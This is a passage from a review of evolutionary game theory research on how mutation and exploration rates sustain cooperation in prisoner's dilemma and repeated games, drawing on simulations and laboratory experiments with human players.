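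On a network, the initial exploration rate can matter long after exploration has stopped. *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* (Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos, 2021) simulated 1,000 players on networks where a few players have many neighbours and most have few. They played a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.25, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.25, without punishers. Players switched strategy at every turn at first, and the rate then fell by 5% at regular intervals until almost nobody explored.

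Cooperation always ended lower than in simulations without exploration, and it vanished when β was above 0.5. Without exploration, such a network has a tipping point, and a population that starts above it moves towards full cooperation. Frequent exploration removes the tipping point and draws the population to a single mixed state. When exploration fades and the tipping point returns, the population can be below it. Slower declines in the exploration rate reduced cooperation more.

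Pinheiro and colleagues used the term "leaders" for players with more than two thirds of the largest number of neighbours in the network. If the leaders' exploration rate fell faster than everyone else's, the result changed, and cooperation could reach 100% at well-chosen values of β. When exploration rates were constant, exploration mainly by the less connected players also raised cooperation by up to 50% above the level without exploration, but only at intermediate β.

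Here exploration raises cooperation without maintaining a third strategy. The gain depends on the network, because in a well-mixed population everyone has the same number of neighbours and no player can have more influence than another. In well-mixed populations of copiers, exploration has to introduce a strategy besides cooperation and defection to raise cooperation well above the floor.

### Signals before the game

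Conditional cooperation can also change what defectors earn, without fines. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) let players send a free signal or stay silent before a donation game. Each of the eight strategies specifies whether to signal, what to do if the other player signals, and what to do if the other is silent. Every strategy carries a reasoning cost except signalling and always cooperating, and staying silent and always defecting.

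The important strategy is to signal and cooperate only with others who signal, so that silent defectors gain nothing. In a well-mixed population of silent defectors, these conditional cooperators incur the reasoning cost in every game but gain b − c only when they meet each other. They earn more than defectors only if their share of the population exceeds the reasoning cost divided by b − c. If that ratio is 0.1, they need a 10% share, but with eight strategies and μ = 0.001, exploration alone maintains only 0.0125%. Accordingly, cooperation in the simulations failed completely in well-mixed populations without exploration and rose only trivially with it.

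When each player has four neighbours, one neighbour of the same type is enough if the reasoning cost is below a quarter of b − c. Song and colleagues simulated 2,500 players on grids, small-world networks (mostly local links with a few long-distance ones) and random networks. On all three, cooperation averaged over many values of the costs was highest when μ was about 0.001.

They explain the peak by a cycle. Conditional cooperators invade the silent defectors, and unconditional cooperators then replace them because they avoid the reasoning cost. The unconditional cooperators lose out to exploiters who stay silent, defect against signallers and cooperate with silent players. Silent defectors finally replace these exploiters. At μ = 0.00001 the population stays stuck in silent defection because the invading strategy appears too rarely. At 0.0001 cooperation reaches high levels, but long periods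 of defection separate the waves of cooperation. At 0.01 and above, random switches break up the groups of cooperators before they can grow.

Exploration did not always increase cooperation. It failed when the reasoning cost was high, because the conditional strategies died out and left only unconditional cooperators and defectors. It also failed when c was large relative to b − c. On networks with a few very well-connected players, cooperation was nearly complete without exploration, and any exploration reduced it.

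## Human players in the laboratory

In laboratory prisoner's dilemmas, people usually cooperate often at first and less later, but cooperation seldom disappears. The cooperation that remains, like the 20% of contributors in public goods games, could come from exploration if people switch strategies at random often enough. Testing this idea requires a measured exploration rate. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) estimated one from the choices of individual players.

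### The experiment

In 2003 and 2004, 400 first-semester biology students in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn played in 25 groups of 16. A computer placed each group on a 4×4 grid with joined edges, so everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, players chose to cooperate or defect, making the same choice for all four neighbours. The payoff from each neighbour was T = 40, R = 30, P = 10 or S = 0 euro cents. After every round, players saw their own choice and earnings and those of their neighbours. They did not know who the others were or how many rounds there would be.

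In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same throughout. In the other 10, the computer reshuffled the grid after every round, and players could not see what their new neighbours had done before.

T − R and P − S are both 10 cents, so this is the donation game with c = 10 and b = 30, plus a fixed 10 cents per encounter. Cooperating cost a player 40 cents a round, whatever the neighbours did.

Cooperation started at 70.0% with fixed neighbours and 70.6% with reshuffled ones, then fell in both cases, with no significant difference between them. The players' earnings give a rough estimate of average cooperation over the whole experiment, because a group that cooperated a fraction x of the time earned 10 + 20x euros per player on average. Median earnings were 15.40 euros with fixed neighbours and 15.00 with reshuffled ones, which correspond to cooperation of about 27% and 25%.

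### Separating random switches from copying

A player whose four neighbours all made the same choice as the player cannot switch by copying them, so Traulsen and colleagues count a switch in this situation as a mutation. In the fixed groups, defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time (1,400 situations), and cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 28% of the time (45 situations). With two actions, a switch rate of 25% means μ = 0.5, far higher than most models assume.

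The two percentages probably describe different stages of the game. If players chose independently, an initial cooperation rate of 70% would produce about 40 cooperators surrounded by cooperators in the first round alone. Defectors surrounded by defectors became common only later.

Traulsen and colleagues also fitted a simple rule to all 5,760 decisions in the fixed groups. With probability μ, a player chooses at random. Otherwise the player copies the best-earning neighbour, or keeps the old choice if no neighbour earned more. At the start, 38% of decisions contradicted pure copying, and this share shrank by about 4% per round. Half of all random choices agree with copying by chance, so μ is twice the share of contradictions. It was 0.76 at the start and about 0.30 by the last round. Simulations with these rates reproduced the observed decline in cooperation and gave nearly the same result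 for fixed and reshuffled neighbours.

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the same data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and included the reshuffled groups. They measured how often players switched when all their neighbours had made the same choice as them. The fitted rate started at 45% with fixed neighbours and 49% with reshuffled ones, and shrank by about 5% per round in both, reaching 15% and 13% by round 25. The difference was again not significant, so players explored about equally often whether or not they would meet the same people again.

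### The measured rate in the formula

The formula for x* assumes random meetings, so it applies better to the reshuffled groups. The best-earning neighbour was almost always a defector, so selection was about as strong as it can be, at least if players copied the best earner whenever they did not explore. In that case c in the formula becomes 1 − μ. The table compares the result with the curve that Grujić and colleagues fitted to the cooperation level, which starts at 49% and loses 6% of its value per round.

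| Round | Switch rate with nobody to copy | μ | Formula for x* | Fitted cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.98 | 49% | 49% |
| 10 | 30% | 0.60 | 35% | 28% |
| 25 | 13% | 0.27 | 15% | 11% |

The formula gives about the right level of cooperation and the right decline, though its later values are somewhat too high. Players did not always copy the better earner, and with looser copying the formula gives still higher values. At exploration rates of 1% or less, which are common in theoretical work, it would give at most about 0.5% cooperation. Exploration at the measured rate is therefore more than enough to produce the cooperation that remained.

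The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two quantities are not independent. A defector among defectors who cooperates in the next round counts as both a mutant and a cooperator, and defectors among defectors made 24% of all decisions in the fixed groups. If a quarter of the players in any situation cooperated on purpose, out of kindness or in the hope of a response, the measured switch rate of defectors and the level of cooperation would both be 25%, and the formula would fit about as well as it does now. A proper test would need to measure μ in one setting and use it to predict cooperation in another. Traulsen and Glynatsi (2023), in *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, similarly warn against matching the average cooperation in an experiment to a simulation without also comparing how the two change over time.

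Exploration cannot explain the 70% cooperation in the first round, because players who pick at random between two actions cooperate half of the time. Heuer and Orland (2019), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found 75% cooperation in a game with no later rounds, in which 48 students made a single choice for ten anonymous encounters without feedback. Another 49 students could decide in how many of the ten encounters to cooperate, and they chose 60% on average. Those who expected more cooperation from others also cooperated more (a correlation of 0.40). People thus arrive with a tendency to cooperate that depends partly on what they expect of others. The fitted curve in the table starts at 49%, so it misses the high cooperation in the first round.

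### Did exploring pay?

In *The Future of Social Experimenting*, a comment on the experiment, Helbing and Yu (2010) ask whether people's noisy behavior is a mistake or a choice. They compare simulations with and without random switches and find that over 25 rounds the switches raise both cooperation and average earnings above those from pure copying. They conclude that the randomness was profitable for the players and may serve a purpose.

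As in the large population, random switches raise the average payoff, although cooperators still earn less than defectors. In the reshuffled groups, each additional round of cooperation went with about 30 cents less in total earnings. A player who wanted more money therefore had no reason to explore by cooperating, but one who wanted to raise the group's earnings did.

Helbing and Yu also suggest that 25 rounds may be too few. By their calculation, if each player's payoff includes a game against itself, cooperation would recover after about 40 rounds, once exploration had faded enough for groups of cooperating neighbours to survive. They recommend experiments of at least 60 rounds. Two larger experiments on grids, in Madrid and Zaragoza, ran for 47 and 52 rounds, and cooperation did not recover in either.

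### Cooperating because one just cooperated

*Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (Cimini and Sánchez, 2014) offers a different account of the same data, without a separate process of mutation. It describes a rule called moody conditional cooperation. Players who cooperated in the last round are more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours cooperated. Players who defected cooperate next time with a fairly low probability that depends little on what their neighbours did. Cimini and Sánchez count at least five independent experiments that show this pattern, including a reanalysis of the German one.

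Grujić and colleagues fitted the rule to the German data. After cooperating, a player cooperated again with probability 0.20 if no neighbour had cooperated and 0.55 if all four had. After defecting, the corresponding probabilities were 0.22 and 0.14. If neighbours are random, the share of cooperators x settles where

x = x(0.20 + 0.35x) + (1 − x)(0.22 − 0.08x),

which gives x = 22%. The rule thus sustains a steady minority of cooperators, close to the observed average.

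It does so because defectors surrounded by defectors start cooperating 22% of the time. The other description treats these switches as mutations, so the level of cooperation does not distinguish between the two. When no neighbour cooperates, the chance of cooperating is nearly the same after cooperating (0.20) as after defecting (0.22), as one would expect if players explored at random and otherwise defected. The descriptions differ in mixed neighbourhoods. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour usually sees the defector earning more. If players copied the best earner and explored at μ = 0.5, such a cooperator would usually have a 25% chance of cooperating again. Under the fitted rule, the chance is 46%.

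Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, tested copying directly in the German, Madrid and Zaragoza data, which together cover 1,034 players with fixed neighbours. Between 63% and 76% of choices matched the last choice of the best-earning neighbour. But that neighbour was usually a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be copying. They therefore kept each player's sequence of choices and shuffled the players' positions on the grid, which removes any influence of neighbours. The match with the best earner hardly changed. (In the 2012 analysis of the German data, a similar test did find slightly more copying than chance would produce.)

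They also examined the finding that players switch strategies more often the more a neighbour with the other strategy earns, which Traulsen and colleagues had described with the pairwise comparison rule. The dependence on earnings disappeared when they compared only players with the same number of cooperating neighbours. Simulated players who followed the moody rule and ignored earnings produced the same apparent dependence, but simulated players who followed pairwise comparison did not show the moody pattern.

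This is a stronger objection to mutation-selection balance among people than the question of what to call a switch, because the balance requires selection, which depends on payoffs. If players respond to what others do rather than to what others earn, the formula for x* fits the data without describing how the players decide.

Cimini and Sánchez asked how a rule like the moody one could arise. They simulated populations whose members adjusted the probabilities in the rule by copying successful players, by choosing the best reply or by reinforcement learning, in which people repeat what satisfied them and avoid what did not. Only reinforcement learning produced stable probabilities similar to those in the experiments, with cooperation around 30% both in well-mixed populations and on networks. This happened when players expected a payoff between P and R. A defector among defectors earns only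 P, so it is dissatisfied and drifts back towards cooperation, which is the aspiration effect described earlier for individual learners.

### Confusion about the game

Some players may cooperate because they do not understand which choice earns them more. In the models this would count as exploration, but it should become less common as players learn. The measured switch rate did fall, from 49% to 13% in the reshuffled groups. The German players confirmed that they had understood the instructions, but this is weak evidence that they had.

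The clearest evidence for confusion comes from public goods games against computers. In 2002 Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban had people play in groups where all the other members were computers with preset contributions, so people had no reason to contribute out of kindness or strategy. They still contributed about half as much as people in groups of humans. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West reported in 2016 that people also adjust their contributions to those of computers, much as they do with humans. Some of what looks like conditional cooperation may therefore be misunderstanding too.

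Confusion alone is unlikely to explain cooperation. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) quizzed 144 players before the game on what they would earn in several situations. Cooperation still began at about 50% and fell to about 30% after ten rounds. However, players could pass such a quiz without realizing that defecting always earns more.

### People who cooperate every time

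If the same people keep cooperating even though it lowers their payoffs, neither confusion nor exploration explains it well. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) looked for such people over a much longer time than a laboratory session allows. In the study, 94 people played up to 400 games online over 20 weekdays. Each game lasted ten rounds against one randomly chosen partner, with T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 1.

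In the first week, players began to defect earlier and earlier in each game, mostly in the last few rounds. Then cooperation stopped declining. In at least 80% of their games from the seventh day on, 36 players (almost 40%) cooperated until their partner defected. They earned less than the others on every day after the first. In a survey at the end, 38 players said they had deliberately cooperated for as long as their partner did, including 33 of these 36.

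Random switching could hardly produce such consistency. At the 13% switch rate seen at the end of the German experiment, a player would play ten rounds without a random defection only about a quarter of the time.

In the survey, some players mentioned the other person's earnings, some mentioned fairness or guilt, others thought that cooperating paid in the long run, and some gave no reason beyond the rule itself. The players met the same partner ten times in a row and cooperated in more than 84% of all choices. The experiment shows that steady cooperators exist, but it provides less evidence about why cooperation persists at 15% or 25% among people who play with several neighbours at once.

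The German data contain no steady cooperators. None of the 400 players cooperated in every round, and in the fixed groups nobody cooperated in more than 65% of rounds. Nearly everyone cooperated some of the time, as one would expect from exploration. But players were not all alike. Eleven never cooperated, whereas fewer than one in 400 would have defected throughout if everyone had cooperated independently at the average rate for each round. The Madrid experiment had many more players who never cooperated, and a few players in Madrid and Zaragoza cooperated most of the time.

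### Telling exploration from deliberate cooperation

As with individual learners, we can tell exploration from stable types by recording who cooperated. If everyone explores at the same rate, someone who cooperated yesterday is no more likely than others to cooperate tomorrow. A single short session can be misleading, though. More than 40% of Mao and colleagues' players looked like steady cooperators at first, but some of them stopped cooperating after several days.

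Varying the cost of cooperating distinguishes exploration from noisy choice. It also helps to distinguish exploration from most kinds of generosity, which should decline as the cost rises. Someone who cooperates on principle might ignore the cost, as an explorer does, but would cooperate nearly every time. It therefore works best to vary the cost and also measure how often each person cooperates, using the same people over many rounds.

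The existing experiments allow a rough version of the payoff test. In Madrid and Zaragoza, P and S were both zero, so cooperating among defectors cost nothing, whereas in Germany it cost 40 cents a round. Players surrounded by defectors cooperated much less often in Germany, and Grujić and colleagues attribute this to the payoffs, the wording of the instructions or both. The German instructions explicitly mentioned cooperation, while those in Madrid and Zaragoza used neutral colours. The German wording should if anything have encouraged cooperation, so the payoffs are the more likely cause. If so, many apparent mutations were choices that depended on the cost.

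Grujić and Lenaerts tested the effect of seeing other people's earnings more directly. In five of their nine groups, players saw both the choices and the earnings of their neighbours, and in the other four they saw only the choices. The payoffs were T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, and each group played 50 rounds. Players who saw earnings switched more often the further they lagged behind a neighbour, and they cooperated somewhat less overall. Their choices also became less variable over time, which Grujić and Lenaerts interpret as less exploration, while variability stayed constant in the other groups. This is better evidence on copying than the earlier reanalysis because it compares players with and without the information, and it suggests that some selection by earnings takes place. It also suggests that the exploration rate depends on what people can learn from others, so a rate measured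 in one experiment may not apply to another.

Cooperation also depends on group size. Eke Rubini, Grujić and Cabrales had people play repeatedly in groups of two to five. In pairs, cooperation fell at first and then rose above 80%, which did not happen in larger groups. Exploration that favours neither action cannot keep cooperation above one half, so the pairs must have cooperated for other reasons. With a single partner, a player can respond to a defection without also hurting anyone who cooperated.

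## The repeated game, where mutation can do more than keep a trickle

When two players meet for many rounds, a strategy is a rule for responding to the partner's past moves, and mutation introduces new rules. Some of these, such as tit-for-tat (TFT), earn more than always defecting (AllD) once enough players follow them. If mutation produces enough of these players, selection can then spread cooperation further, whereas in the one-round game selection removes every cooperator that mutation creates. Whether cooperation spreads depends largely on whether the players know when the game will end and on which rules the mutants adopt.

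### When everyone knows the last round

Suppose the game has a fixed number of rounds, r. Nobody can retaliate against a defection in the last round, so defecting there always earns a higher payoff than cooperating. If everyone defects in the last round, a player loses nothing later by defecting in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

Evolution without mutation leads to the same result. Nachbar (1992), in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, considered players who follow TFT for the first x rounds and defect in all later ones, so that x = 0 is AllD and x = r is full TFT. If everyone plays full TFT, a player who defects only in the last round earns T there instead of R and does better than everyone else. Once such players have taken over, defecting in the last two rounds does better, and so on down to AllD. In Nachbar's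 simulations, partial cooperation sometimes flourished for long periods before it disappeared. Cressman (1996), in *Evolutionary stability in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, proved that mutual defection is stable in this game, and that from any initial mixture of strategies the population converges to a Nash equilibrium, which here means defection in every round.

McNamara, Barta and Houston (2004), in *Variation in behaviour promotes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that mutation can stop the decline in cooperation. In their version, the game lasts up to a fixed number of rounds but ends early if either player defects. A player with strategy n cooperates for n rounds and then defects. In simulations, small values of n won when mutations were rare, as the backward argument predicts, but players with larger n did better when mutations were common.

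If everyone has the same n, it is best to stop cooperating one round earlier. With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting one round early earns 5, while cooperating in that round and then defecting together earns 3 + 1. But if partners differ, a player who defects now may lose a partner who would have cooperated for many more rounds. If unplayed rounds earn nothing and a fraction h of the remaining partners defects in each round, defecting now earns 5(1 − h) + h on average. Cooperating now and defecting in the next round earns (1 − h)(3 + 5(1 − h) + h), which is higher when h is below one half. Selection alone would make all players alike and remove this advantage, but mutation keeps them different.

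McNamara and Leimar (2010), in *Variation and the response to variation as a basis for successful cooperation*, apply the same reasoning more widely. Variation makes it worth taking a chance on a partner who might be cooperative. If players can also leave a partner for a better one, variation makes it worth being choosy, and uncooperative players do worse because others reject them.

### Playing against mutants and against their descendants

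Spichtig and Egas asked whether such results depend on the strategies that mutants can adopt. They define a mutant as an individual whose strategy differs from its parent's, so offspring that inherit a mutant's strategy are not mutants. Mutation affects a strategy's payoff directly when the strategy plays against mutants, on whom selection has not yet acted. It affects the payoff indirectly when the strategy plays against mutants' descendants, whose numbers selection has already changed. To test whether mutation changes the direction of selection, they ask whether any strategy earns more than AllD, either permanently or from time to time.

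On Nachbar's ladder, the direct effect can favour cooperation, because every mutant except AllD rewards cooperation and answers defection with defection. If mutants pick all steps of the ladder equally often, the best rule against them is to follow TFT for x rounds, where x is the largest whole number for which

(r + 1 − x)(R − P) > T − S.

With the textbook payoffs and ten rounds, x is 8. This rule earns 5.8 more per game than AllD against an average mutant, and 1 less against AllD. If all non-mutants played AllD, the rule would do better overall once mutants made up about 15% of the population. With 100 rounds the threshold is only about 1%, because a player still risks just one bad round but can gain many more rounds of cooperation.

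Spichtig and Egas then let mutants adopt any deterministic strategy, meaning any rule that specifies a move after every possible sequence of the partner's moves. There are 8 such rules for two rounds, 128 for three and 32,768 for four. For every rule that rewards cooperation, another rewards defection in the same way, so half of the mutants cooperate in any round, whatever their partners did before. Because cooperating with mutants doesn't make them cooperate more, AllD earns the most against them, and the direct effect works against cooperation.

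With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and three rounds, the share of cooperative moves settled at 0.0014 for μ = 0.001, 0.0148 for μ = 0.01 and 0.1844 for μ = 0.1. These levels are about three times those of the one-round game. Results were similar with two rounds (0.012 at μ = 0.01 and 0.141 at μ = 0.1) and with four (0.013 and 0.171).

AllD was still the most common strategy and earned the highest payoff, so mutation and selection balance here much as they do in the one-round game. Cooperation is higher at this balance partly because a mutant that cooperates with defectors in only one of three rounds loses a third of its payoff instead of all of it, so its descendants last longer. The rest of the increase comes from players who defect against AllD but cooperate after a partner has cooperated. These responsive defectors behave differently from AllD only when they meet one of the rare cooperators,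 so selection hardly acts on them and they accumulate. A player who cooperates first and then defects can exploit them. In the two-round game, balancing mutation and selection for all eight strategies gives a population with about 13% responsive defectors when μ is small. The resulting share of cooperative moves is about 1.2μ, which agrees with the simulated value at μ = 0.01.

Income from outside the game raises these levels, as it does in the one-round game, because it weakens selection. The table shows the share of cooperative moves in the three-round game.

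| Outside income K | μ = 0.001 | μ = 0.01 | μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0014 | 0.0148 | 0.1844 |
| 5 | 0.0038 | 0.0382 | 0.3294 |
| 20 | 0.0109 | 0.1002 | 0.43 |

### Cycles of exploitation

The outcome changes when mutual defection earns almost nothing. With P = 0.05 and three rounds, the population still settled at μ = 0.00001, 0.01 and 0.1, but it cycled endlessly at 0.0001 and 0.001.

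Each cycle starts with a population of mostly AllD players. Nobody cooperates, so responsive defectors earn the same as AllD and mutation makes them more common. A player who cooperates in the first round and defects afterwards loses P − S in that round, but then earns T instead of P at least once from every responsive defector. Such one-time cooperators spread once the share of responsive defectors exceeds (P − S)/(T − P). This threshold is 25% for P = 1 but about 1% for P = 0.05. In the simulation at μ = 0.001, one-time cooperators reached 54% of the population. AllD players then earned T from them in the first round without ever cooperating, so AllD spread again and reached 92%.

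Cooperation averaged over a cycle at μ = 0.001 was higher than the steady level at μ = 0.01, although there were ten times fewer mutants. The effect is indirect, because one-time cooperators live off the descendants of earlier mutants. It also depends on strong selection. The cycles disappeared when K rose above 3 at μ = 0.001 and above 45 at μ = 0.0001. Populations playing four rounds fluctuated under more conditions than those playing three, and did so irregularly over the 10,000 generations that Spichtig and Egas simulated.

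They call the result exploitative cooperation. When TFT players spread among defectors, they cooperate mostly with each other, so mutual cooperation is more common than expected by chance. In these cycles it was less common than that, because the decisive cooperative moves took place between players with different strategies, one exploiting the other. Average payoffs did rise while one-time cooperators were spreading.

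Spichtig and Egas conclude that the cooperation McNamara and colleagues found is a special case that arises because most of the mutants are reciprocators. This is a good reason not to treat it as a general effect of mutation. But drawing mutants equally from all deterministic strategies is also a strong assumption, because it makes a rule that cooperates only after a defection as likely as TFT. Spichtig and Egas allow that cooperation may evolve more widely if people choose mainly among reciprocal rules. The laboratory players in the previous section were more likely to repeat their cooperation when more neighbours had cooperated, which fits that possibility better than an even mixture of all rules.

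### How mutation keeps a cycle going

If the players don't know when the game will end, the backward argument has no last round to start from. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2014), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied an infinitely long game between AllD, TFT and AllC (always cooperate) in a very large population, with the textbook payoffs. TFT players also pay a small cost k per round for keeping track of their partner. If d, t and a are the shares of AllD, TFT and AllC, the average payoffs per round are

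1 + 4a for AllD,

3 − 2d − k for TFT,

3 − 3d for AllC.

Suppose nearly everyone defects at first. TFT players lose only the first round to a defector, which does not matter in an infinitely long game, and they earn 3 instead of 1 when they meet each other. If there are no AllC players, TFT does better than AllD once its share exceeds k/2. As TFT spreads, the share of defectors falls. Once it drops below k, AllC earns more than TFT, because avoiding the cost k is worth more than protection against defectors. AllC then spreads, and once it makes up about half of the population, defectors earn more than anyone else and spread again.

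Without mutation, this sequence does not repeat forever. The population ends in AllD for any positive k, because TFT eventually becomes too rare to spread again. Mutation can prevent this. If mutants choose among the three strategies equally often, new TFT players appear among defectors at the rate μ/3. Selection removes them at the rate t(k − 2t), which is never more than k²/8. When μ exceeds about 3k²/8, selection cannot keep up, and TFT always takes off again. For k = 0.1 this requires a μ of only about 0.004. (Toupo and colleagues' mutation rates are a third of the μ used here, since theirs is the chance of switching to one particular other strategy.)

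The population then cycles indefinitely from AllD to TFT to AllC and back. Just below the threshold, it may cycle or remain mostly defectors, depending on where it starts. If μ rises above about k²/2, the cycle shrinks to a steady mixture in which, for small k, nearly half of the players follow TFT, nearly half follow AllC, and only a fraction of about k follow AllD. Mutation rates far below 1% can sustain a cooperating majority in the repeated game, whereas the same rates sustain less than 1% cooperators in the one-round game unless selection is weak.

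The cycles don't require mutants of every kind. Toupo and colleagues allowed only one strategy to mutate into one other and tried all six possibilities. Each produced stable cycles for some values of μ and k, even when the only mutation turned TFT players into defectors. In one example, where 8% of AllD players' offspring became AllC and k was 0.04, defectors were almost absent except in brief spikes. They conjecture that any pattern of mutation can start such cycles if μ and k are small enough, though they have checked only a handful of patterns. In 2005, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak had found the same cycle in finite populations, which spent most of their time near TFT.

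### Groups that tolerate some defectors

Reciprocity is harder in groups, because a player who stops cooperating to punish one defector also hurts the cooperators. Eriksson and Lindgren, in *The effect of finite population size on the evolutionary dynamics*, model this with players who each cooperate as long as a certain number of others do. Everyone except unconditional defectors cooperates at first. Players who see too few cooperators then defect, which may lead others to defect, until nobody wants to change.

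With groups of six, T = 1.6, R = 1, P = 0.33 and S = 0, extremely rare mutation leads to a stable mixture of unconditional defectors and players who cooperate only if at least two others do. The larger the group, the less cooperation such mixtures contain. In groups of six at a mutation rate of μ = 0.0001, however, the population cycles. It spends short periods near the stable mixture and long periods with a high level of cooperation, during which the shares of the strategies slowly drift. Such rare mutation matters because selection near the stable mixture is very weak, so new mutants arrive before the population can settle there.

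Chance can disrupt these cycles even in large populations. With 100 million individuals, the simulated population behaved like an infinite one. With one million, the cycles continued but varied in length. With 10,000, the population switched between irregular cycles and more stable mixtures of three or more strategies.

### Why mutation helps generous players

Most studies of open-ended games have assumed the rare-mutation limit described earlier, in which the whole population nearly always follows one strategy. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) varies the mutation rate instead. In its model, players meet for infinitely many rounds of the donation game. Each cooperates with probability p after the partner cooperated and with probability q after the partner defected. AllD is p = q = 0, AllC is p = q = 1, and TFT is p = 1 and q = 0. Generous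 tit-for-tat (GTFT) has p = 1 and a q between 0 and 1, so it sometimes forgives a defection. Strategies spread by pairwise comparison with b = 1 and β = 10, and a mutant picks p and q at random.

When mutation is extremely rare, there is little cooperation once c/b exceeds 1/2. With 100 players and a mutation rate of μ = 0.01, the population reaches high levels of cooperation even above that ratio. At this population size, the mutation rates that best support cooperation are between 0.01 and 0.03, or between 0.03 and 0.05 if players also take their own last move into account.

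Cooperation rises and falls as the mutation rate μ changes. At μ = 1 everyone picks a strategy at random, and half of all moves are cooperative. As μ falls, cooperation first drops towards zero, because AllD earns the most against a random mixture of strategies. Cooperation jumps to a high level at around μ = 0.1 and is close to zero again near μ = 0.0001.

Tkadlec and colleagues explain the jump and the second decline with a smaller model that contains only AllD, AllC and one kind of GTFT, with 100 players, c = 0.7 and q = 0.1. Two GTFT players earn b − c = 0.3 each per round. Against a defector, a GTFT player cooperates a tenth of the time and loses 0.07 per round, while the defector gains 0.1. A single player of either strategy does badly in a population of the other, so each strategy can persist once it is common. Without AllC, GTFT earns more than AllD once it makes up 26% of the population.

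When mutation is rare, GTFT seldom reaches that share, because a single mutant's line usually dies out. When mutation is more frequent, several GTFT lines can exist at once and support each other, so chance can more easily carry them past the threshold, after which selection makes GTFT spread. This is the main difference from the one-round game, where cooperators lose to defectors however common mutation makes them.

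Mutation also helps GTFT persist. Without defectors, GTFT and AllC players always cooperate and earn the same, so AllC can replace GTFT by chance copying. AllD then easily takes over from AllC. A few mutant defectors prevent this because they exploit AllC players much more than GTFT players. With two defectors in a population of 100, GTFT players earn about 0.013 more per round than AllC players. At β = 10, an AllC player who looks at a GTFT player copies it with probability 53%, while a GTFT player who looks at an AllC player copies it with probability 47%. This small bias, repeated at every update, is enough to hold back the drift towards AllC.

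In this model about 90% of moves were cooperative when μ was between 0.025 and 0.063, and nearly everyone defected when it was below 0.004. Tkadlec and colleagues also prove that, if mutation is extremely rare, a large population spends almost all its time in AllD. This happens because of AllC. With only AllD and GTFT available and q = 0.1, such a population would spend almost all its time cooperating. When they replaced AllC with a second copy of AllD in the simulations, cooperation was high at all sufficiently low mutation rates.

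Mutants can provide some of the benefit without leaving descendants. Tkadlec and colleagues also let players occasionally follow a random rule without passing it on, which leaves only what Spichtig and Egas call the direct effect. Cooperation still rose and fell in the same way, but by less, especially when c was close to b. Earlier work had shown that a suitable mixture of mutants can destabilise any single strategy in a repeated game, whether it cooperates or defects. In Tkadlec and colleagues' simulations, the mutants weakened defection much more than cooperation.

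### Large populations and nearly full cooperation

Martin Nowak's *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* extends these simulations to much larger populations and to costs almost as high as the benefit. Each player has four probabilities of cooperating, one for each combination of its own and its partner's last moves. Players accumulate payoffs from only two partners on average, which makes the simulations fast enough for populations of up to 100,000.

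With b = 1, c = 0.95, N = 1,000 and β = 100, the population spends more time defecting than cooperating when μ is below 0.0001. At a μ of about 0.0003, cooperative periods take up more than 90% of the time, and between about 0.005 and 0.05 the population cooperates nearly all the time. Above 0.05, random choices overwhelm selection, and cooperation stays at an intermediate level.

To see why, Nowak measured how long populations stay in each state, using a weaker selection strength of β = 10. With 1,000 players and very rare mutation, a period of defection lasted about 80,000 generations. At μ = 0.005 it lasted only a few hundred, because mutation supplied TFT-like players more often. Such players lose almost nothing to defectors and need only a small group to succeed. If everyone makes mistakes in one move out of 10,000, two TFT players cooperate about half the time, since each mistake starts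 a long series of retaliation, and earn 0.025 per round. That is enough for TFT to do better than AllD once it makes up about 0.4% of the population, or four players in 1,000. Players who forgive more easily can then replace TFT, because they recover from mistakes.

Mutation also prolongs periods of cooperation, but only in large populations. With 1,000 players, cooperative periods lasted longest when μ was about 0.0003. They lasted around 50,000 generations, 2.5 times as long as when mutation is very rare. The population usually loses cooperation when its reciprocators drift towards being too forgiving, and in a large population mutation maintains a variety of strategies that slows this drift. With 100 players, mutation only shortened the cooperative periods. Intermediate mutation rates still produced the most cooperation, because they shortened the periods of defection more, but the peak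 level of cooperation was much lower than with 1,000 players.

Cooperation remained high with costs of up to 0.997 in populations of 1,000 and 10,000, though with more variation between runs, and collapsed at 0.998. At such costs, cooperation produces hardly any surplus, and it becomes harder for a population to escape defection. But in separate simulations with c = 0.99, cooperation failed entirely in populations below about 2,500, so it is unclear how large a population cooperation needs at such costs. Stronger selection did not always help. At β = 10,000 the range of suitable mutation rates narrowed, because defectors then rarely copy a strategy that does even slightly worse.

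These results depend on which strategies mutation tends to produce. In Nowak's main simulations, each of a mutant's four probabilities has a one-third chance of being almost 0, a one-third chance of being almost 1, and otherwise takes a random value in between. One mutant in 81 is therefore TFT apart from rare mistakes. With 1,000 players and μ = 0.01, such a mutant appears about every eight generations. If all values were equally likely, close copies of TFT would be far rarer, and Nowak reports that the process then works much worse. García and Traulsen likewise found less cooperation when a mutation could change only parts of a strategy than when it could produce any strategy. Nowak's result is therefore strong evidence that frequent mutation can produce nearly full cooperation, but weaker evidence that it does so in a particular species, because that species' mutations may rarely produce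 reciprocators.

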